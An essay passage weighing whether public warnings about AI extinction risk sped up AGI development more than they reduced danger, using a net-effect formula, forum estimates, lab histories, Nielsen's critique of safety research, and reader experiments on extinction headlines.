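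Suppose that without the warnings, AGI would arrive in 2040 after eight years of serious safety research, and that with them it arrives in 2036 after 22 years. The warnings then bring AGI four years sooner but add 14 years of research. The early years of that research may have been worth little, since researchers had no powerful models to study, so counting years does not show whether the warnings helped overall.

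In an online debate about OpenAI, one participant argued that if language models were always going to come before AGI, OpenAI may have brought them forward by more than it brought AGI forward. People would then have longer to study weaker systems before the dangerous ones arrived. They would have no extra time if OpenAI moved both dates by the same amount.

The net effect can be broken into parts:

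*net effect ≈ m × a − s − g − l*

Here *m* is the number of months by which the warnings brought AGI forward, and *a* is the danger added by each month lost. The other three terms are reductions in danger: *s* from additional safety research, *g* from governments' greater ability to act, and *l* from having more careful people in the lead. If the warnings put less careful people in the lead, *l* is negative. The sum is approximate because each part affects the others.

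### Estimates of acceleration

In the 2021 interview *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing*, Berger, then co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, described Nielsen's view that one of the biggest effects of effective altruists' worry about AI was to cause the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI and to speed up AI in general. Berger said he had seen little effort within the movement to grapple with this possibility, though he did not say that Nielsen was right or that the acceleration was clearly bad.

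In the Salon article, Émile Torres goes further, calling it plausible that without the people who warned of doom "there probably wouldn't be an AGI race right now at all". Supporting that claim requires evidence about what Google and others would have done without those people, and a list of their links to the labs cannot provide it.

Some commenters on online forums have offered numbers. One guessed that if OpenAI had not bet on scaling up its GPT models, someone else would have matched ChatGPT's abilities 3 to 7 years later, but called this "just my eyeballing".

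Another commenter guessed in 2023 that Anthropic had already brought advanced AI forward by 3 to 5 months. The commenter reasoned that OpenAI had probably released ChatGPT and GPT-4 early because Anthropic was close behind, and that every new feature pushed rivals to match it. The commenter expected the effect to grow as AI began to improve itself.

Their opponent in the debate replied that releasing a product some months earlier does not bring AGI forward by as many months. OpenAI would have continued its research while it held ChatGPT back, and the companies already at the frontier had enough money to work at nearly full speed. Policymakers would also have started paying attention later, which would have cancelled part of the benefit of waiting. This reply is persuasive about the size of the effect, but a release that changes what every competitor does may speed up more than one product.

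The smallest estimate comes from a discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a 2023 essay by Paul Christiano. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the training method that helped make ChatGPT polite and useful. One participant supposed ChatGPT had added $10 billion to total AI investment of $200–500 billion, an increase of 2% to 5%, and guessed that this would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. Another thought ChatGPT and similar products might account for $50–125 billion. If the effect grew in proportion, AGI would arrive about one to six months sooner.

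Concern about AI can also slow its development. Christiano has predicted that such concern would cause a delay of 3 to 6 months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and 1 to 2 years in his typical bad scenario. The pauses OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 mostly lasted weeks, so they are not yet close to the longer delay.

These figures cannot simply be added up, because some concern the release of a chatbot and others the arrival of AGI. They also describe past warnings, whose effects may differ from those of a new one. When few researchers took AGI seriously, a warning could introduce the idea to talented people who then set out to build it. Most of the field has now heard of AGI, so a new warning would introduce the idea to fewer people. Critics reply that OpenAI and Anthropic, which both grew partly out of the safety movement, still produce much of the progress.

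### Would others have built large models?

Fear of AI had little to do with the main research behind today's models. Hinton's group trained AlexNet, its winning entry in the 2012 image-recognition contest, on graphics cards made for video games. Google started Google Brain in 2011 because it saw uses for neural networks in its own products. Google researchers designed the transformer, published in 2017, largely for machine translation. Without the warnings, the world would still have had fast chips, large neural networks and a design suited to language.

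The labs' distinctive contribution was to spend heavily on scaling before it had proved profitable. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to developers in June 2020, and Google announced PaLM, a language model about three times as large, in April 2022. Google had the chips and had seen that GPT-3 worked, so the 22-month gap probably understates how long it would have taken to make such an investment without that example.

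Google also had PaLM for seven months before ChatGPT came out, but did not offer the public a comparable chatbot in that time. It therefore seems plausible that such products would have arrived at least two years later if OpenAI had never existed. A seven-year delay is harder to believe, because it would mean that nobody built one until late 2029, despite falling prices for computing power and a large potential market.

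DeepMind and Anthropic probably had less effect on the date. DeepMind spent its early years mainly on systems that learned to play games and put more resources into language models after GPT-3. But it helped provoke OpenAI's founding, so its indirect effect may have been larger. Anthropic began after GPT-3 had shown what scaling could do.

Whether someone's work was replaceable depends on what else is held fixed. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one participant argued that people would have used RLHF, or something equally good, without Christiano's early work on it. The participant's main example was John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT. But Schulman co-founded OpenAI, so his example suggests that OpenAI did not need Christiano. It is weak evidence about whether people would have used such methods if OpenAI had not existed.

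Early money is harder to replace than later money. According to Salon, Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first major funding round, of $124 million. By September 2025 the company could raise about a hundred times as much in a single round, so it mattered far less whether one investor worried about AI risk chose to invest.

Even if OpenAI had a large effect, the warnings are not necessarily responsible for all of it. Suppose there is a 70% chance that OpenAI would not have existed without the warnings, that its absence would have delayed large language models by 30 months, and that half of that delay would have carried over to AGI. The warnings would then have accelerated AGI by an expected 0.7 × 30 × 0.5, or 10.5 months. All three inputs are invented. There is some historical evidence for estimating the first two, but almost none for the third.

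### What the warnings bought

Safety research clearly grew because of the warnings, since a donor who saw no danger would have little reason to fund it. In 2015 the two best-known institutes in the field each had a budget of about $1 million a year. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) reports that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research, and cites this as evidence of how strongly fears about superintelligence shape spending. The amount spent does not measure how much safer the research made people.

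Nielsen thinks much of this research made things worse. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), a talk on artificial superintelligence, he argues that techniques for controlling AI also make it more attractive to customers, governments and the media. RLHF helped make ChatGPT a success, which helped start a much faster race. Nielsen calls such work "market-supplied safety", because companies would pay for most of it anyway to improve their products.

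Nielsen's deeper objection is that even a controllable superintelligence would be dangerous. He argues that it could help people discover cheap ways to cause mass death, and that someone would build a version without safeguards. He cites an experiment in which researchers spent a few hundred dollars on further training to make an open model much more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus. He believes that many of OpenAI's and Anthropic's alignment researchers have raised the chance of extinction or a comparable disaster, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

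If Nielsen is right, some of what looks like *s* belongs in *m*, because the research sped up AI without making it much safer. But someone who thinks loss of control is the main danger can accept that RLHF sped up AI and still consider the research worthwhile. Nielsen thinks control has some use but is a smaller part of safety than the labs assume. He recommends asking whether a piece of work makes AI companies more powerful or helps the rest of society govern and defend itself.

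By that standard, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Californian, New York and Illinois laws are among the better results of the warnings. Their value so far lies mostly in what governments can now learn and might later do, since no lab has publicly attributed a delayed release to any of these laws. So *g* could be close to zero or very large, depending on whether governments use the institute and the laws.

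People disagree just as much about *l*. One forum commenter had expected AGI to come from finance or companies such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook, and considered OpenAI and DeepMind a clear improvement. That argument is weaker for DeepMind now that it is Google's main AI laboratory. The commenter who estimated 3 to 7 years of acceleration thought OpenAI was more careful than perhaps 90% of the companies that might have taken its place, but not careful enough to make up for the lost time.

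### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose the warnings brought AGI forward by 12 months and each lost month added 0.1 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, for a total of 1.2 points. If all the mitigation together lowered the risk by between 0.5 and 3 points, the net effect would be somewhere between an increase of 0.7 points and a decrease of 1.8 points.

Replacing the 12 months with the commenters' estimates changes the answer completely.

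| Source of acceleration | Time gained by AI | Cost at 0.1 points a month | Net effect if mitigation is worth 0.5 to 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra investment after ChatGPT (low estimate) | 1–2 weeks | Under 0.05 points | About 0.5 to 3 points better |
| Anthropic's effect on rivals | 3–5 months | 0.3–0.5 points | Between no change and 2.7 points better |
| Invented example | 12 months | 1.2 points | Between 0.7 points worse and 1.8 points better |
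| OpenAI's bet on scaling | 3–7 years | 3.6–8.4 points | Between 0.6 and 7.9 points worse |

The last row exaggerates the harm if language models arrived years earlier but AGI did not. Each row also attributes one company's or product's entire effect to the warnings, though they explain only part of it.

No evidence supports the figure of 0.1 points a month. With 12 months of acceleration, the break-even figure ranges from about 0.04 to 0.25 points a month, depending on the value of the mitigation. In Gan's race model, a common rule that allows up to a year's delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by 28 points, or more than 2 points a month. But those months come when labs have dangerous systems to study and can put nearly all their computing power into safety. Losing a month in 2012, when only a handful of people worked on the problem, may have raised the risk much less.

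Of the five inputs, *m* has the best evidence, because emails, release dates and funding records show who did what and when. Records also show how much money went to safety research and what powers governments gained, but not how much either reduced the danger. To estimate *l*, outsiders can compare how carefully existing labs behave, but they cannot observe the labs that would have replaced them.

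### What each method can measure

Tracing decisions through documents works best when someone wrote down a reason before the outcome was known, as Altman and Musk did in 2015. It can show that a warning contributed to a decision, but seldom how much. Access to the records is also uneven. OpenAI's early emails are public because its founders ended up in court, while the contract for DeepMind's sale is still private.

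A history based on documents probably also undercounts restraint, because many people who read a warning and stayed out of the field left no company or email archive. Nielsen attended OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015 but declined any further involvement and stopped working on neural networks, partly because he feared the long-run effects. His choice is on record because he later wrote about it. His influence was mixed, though, since OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Anthropic's Chris Olah credit his earlier book on neural networks with helping to bring them into the field.

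A survey could ask experts for the chance of catastrophe now and the chance if nobody had given a warning, then compare each person's two answers. This would make their assumptions explicit. But people tend to give such probabilities in round numbers. In one widely cited survey of machine-learning researchers, the median estimate for an outcome such as human extinction was 5%. Someone who chooses between 5% and 10% is unlikely to reliably estimate a difference of 1 percentage point. Also, nobody can check the second probability, because it concerns a history that did not happen.

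Experts can be tested on smaller predictions. Christiano once predicted that alignment would take up 5% to 50% of total investment in AI, while his debate opponent expected 1% to 5%. Anthropic's figure for safety work, about 6% in one week of July 2026, is a share of its research computing power rather than of total investment. Still, Anthropic probably spends a larger share on safety than most labs, which suggests the lower range may prove closer for the industry.

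Share prices change within minutes of news, and researchers can compare a change with the one they would expect from the wider market's move. If an AI company's shares usually move by 1.5% for each 1% move in the market, they should fall by 3% when the market falls by 2%. If they fall by 5% on the day of a warning, the other 2 percentage points may be a response to it. But other news often arrives on the same day, as when index funds had to buy Anthropic's shares just as Amodei published his second essay.

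Even if a study isolated a warning's effect on share prices, it would measure a change in expected profits, not in danger. Shares might fall because investors expect stricter rules, which could make AI safer, or rise because the warning convinces them that the technology is powerful. Prices are an especially poor guide to the chance of extinction, since no investment would pay out afterwards.

### Experiments on readers

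Experiments avoid much of this confusion because researchers can give similar people different texts and compare the results. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, each of whom took part in only one. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

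Each participant in three groups read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

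Hoes and Gilardi then asked whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the answers, compared with reading nothing. Because they had preregistered 69 hypotheses, they also corrected for the chance that some would appear true by luck.

| Belief | First test | Repeated in the third study |
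|---|---|---|
| AI can cause an existential catastrophe (1–5 scale) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI can cause present harms (1–5 scale) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Present harms would have a large impact (1–10 scale) | −0.42, just short of significance after correction | +0.11, not significant |
| Present harms are likely (1–10 scale) | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |

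The extinction headlines made people take extinction somewhat more seriously, although the effect was weaker in the third study, which used a 1–10 scale. The only sign that the headlines distracted people from present harms was the fall of 0.42, which disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test with more people. Participants in every group still thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

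This is good evidence against the claim that extinction warnings make ordinary readers forget about bias or misinformation, but it provides little evidence about how the warnings affect the danger itself. A few headlines changed beliefs by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and the article does not show how long the change lasted or whether anyone acted on it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, also notes that the result does not settle whether such stories distract institutions, funders and regulators.

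Warning of extinction may also be a poor way to win public support for regulation. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilise them in every demographic group, while threats to jobs and children had the most. It also found that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero after the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, and rose only in August 2025, after news reports linking AI to suicides.

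Trippenbach and colleagues are advocates who want to mobilise the public, and they measured reactions to messages, not later political action. Their paper also came out ten months before Jacob Coxon's warning drew more than 100 million views. They suggest that the response was weak because most people avoid reminders of death, and that members of the AI safety movement are unusual in having acted on such warnings.

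If warnings matter mainly through their effect on a few influential people, the average reader's response may be the wrong thing to measure. A warning can leave thousands of people unmoved and still have a large effect if it prompts Musk, Tallinn or a prime minister to act. An experiment on 10,800 members of the public could easily miss this effect, because one future founder's response would barely change the average.

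Surveys of officials come closer to the people who make decisions. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* draws on surveys from 2022 and 2023, so it can show how opinions changed. It cannot separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT, which the officials would also have heard about. A randomised experiment could separate the two effects by giving otherwise similar officials different texts.

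### Obstacles that better data would not remove

We can observe only one history, and its outcome is not yet known. Even a known outcome would be weak evidence about a small change in risk. Suppose the warnings raised the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 11%. The chance of avoiding catastrophe would then be 89% with the warnings and 90% without them, so avoiding it would provide almost no evidence about whether the warnings had raised the risk. A catastrophe would provide only slightly stronger evidence, and nobody could use that evidence if humanity went extinct.

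The effects also cause one another, so it is hard to avoid double counting. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, hoping to make it safer. That grant counts partly as safety and partly as acceleration. ChatGPT intensified the race, but it also prompted governments to set up institutes and strengthen laws. An estimate that includes ChatGPT among the harms of the warnings should also include some of the regulation that followed among their benefits.

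Some philosophers doubt that anyone can judge the overall consequences of an action. In 2000 James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman's life and cannot know that Adolf Hitler will be among her descendants. Lenman concluded that people are mostly "clueless" about the total consequences of what they do, because almost any action may have enormous effects that nobody can foresee.

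Hilary Greaves argued in 2016 that many such cases are less troubling than they look. The bandit has no reason to think that sparing the woman is more likely to lead to a future tyrant than killing her, so the unknown possibilities cancel out when he decides what to do. Greaves called this simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, people have specific reasons to expect both large good effects and large bad ones, but no clear way to weigh them.

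Warnings about AI belong in the second group. They have led to both companies and laws, so nobody can dismiss their effects as random. Assigning a 50% probability each to net harm and net benefit would hide the uncertainty instead of resolving it. On current evidence, someone could reasonably believe that the warnings did more harm than good, or the reverse, but neither view deserves much confidence.

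But it may still be possible to compare two warnings without knowing whether either does more good than harm. In the earlier example, 12 months of acceleration does 1.2 points of harm and mitigation does 0.5 to 3 points of good. If half of the acceleration came from readers who believed that someone would build AGI regardless, leaving out that claim would avoid 0.6 points of harm. The net effect would then lie between 0.1 points worse and 2.4 points better, an improvement at both ends of the range.

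The conclusion holds only if leaving out the claim weakens mitigation by less than 0.6 points. It might weaken it by more, since officials who think AGI is avoidable may see less need to prepare for it. Researchers can investigate this question, which is much narrower than the effect of every warning since Butler.

### Questions with better prospects

The same experiment could test whether regulators and labs respond differently. Researchers could give legislative staff, national security officials and AI engineers a warning with the inevitability claim randomly included or left out, and ask each person to choose between mandatory testing, a pause and a faster national programme. If job mattered more than wording, the three groups would choose differently whichever version they read. If wording mattered more, adding the inevitability claim would move all three towards the faster programme.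 Their choices would be hypothetical, so researchers would need to check them against real decisions.

Historians could narrow the estimates of acceleration by studying Google's plans before it saw GPT-3. Internal budgets and requests for computing power from 2019 and early 2020 would show whether Google was preparing to train a model of that size, and when it expected to finish. A plan to finish in 2021 would suggest that Google would soon have built a similar model without OpenAI. If there was no such plan, the estimate that OpenAI accelerated progress by several years would be easier to defend.

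Researchers could also study the value of government testing. For each model, a safety institute could record what it found, what it asked the developer to change, and what the developer did before release. It could publish the record after a delay to protect sensitive details. After a few dozen models, outsiders could see how often a government test led to a new safeguard or a postponed launch.
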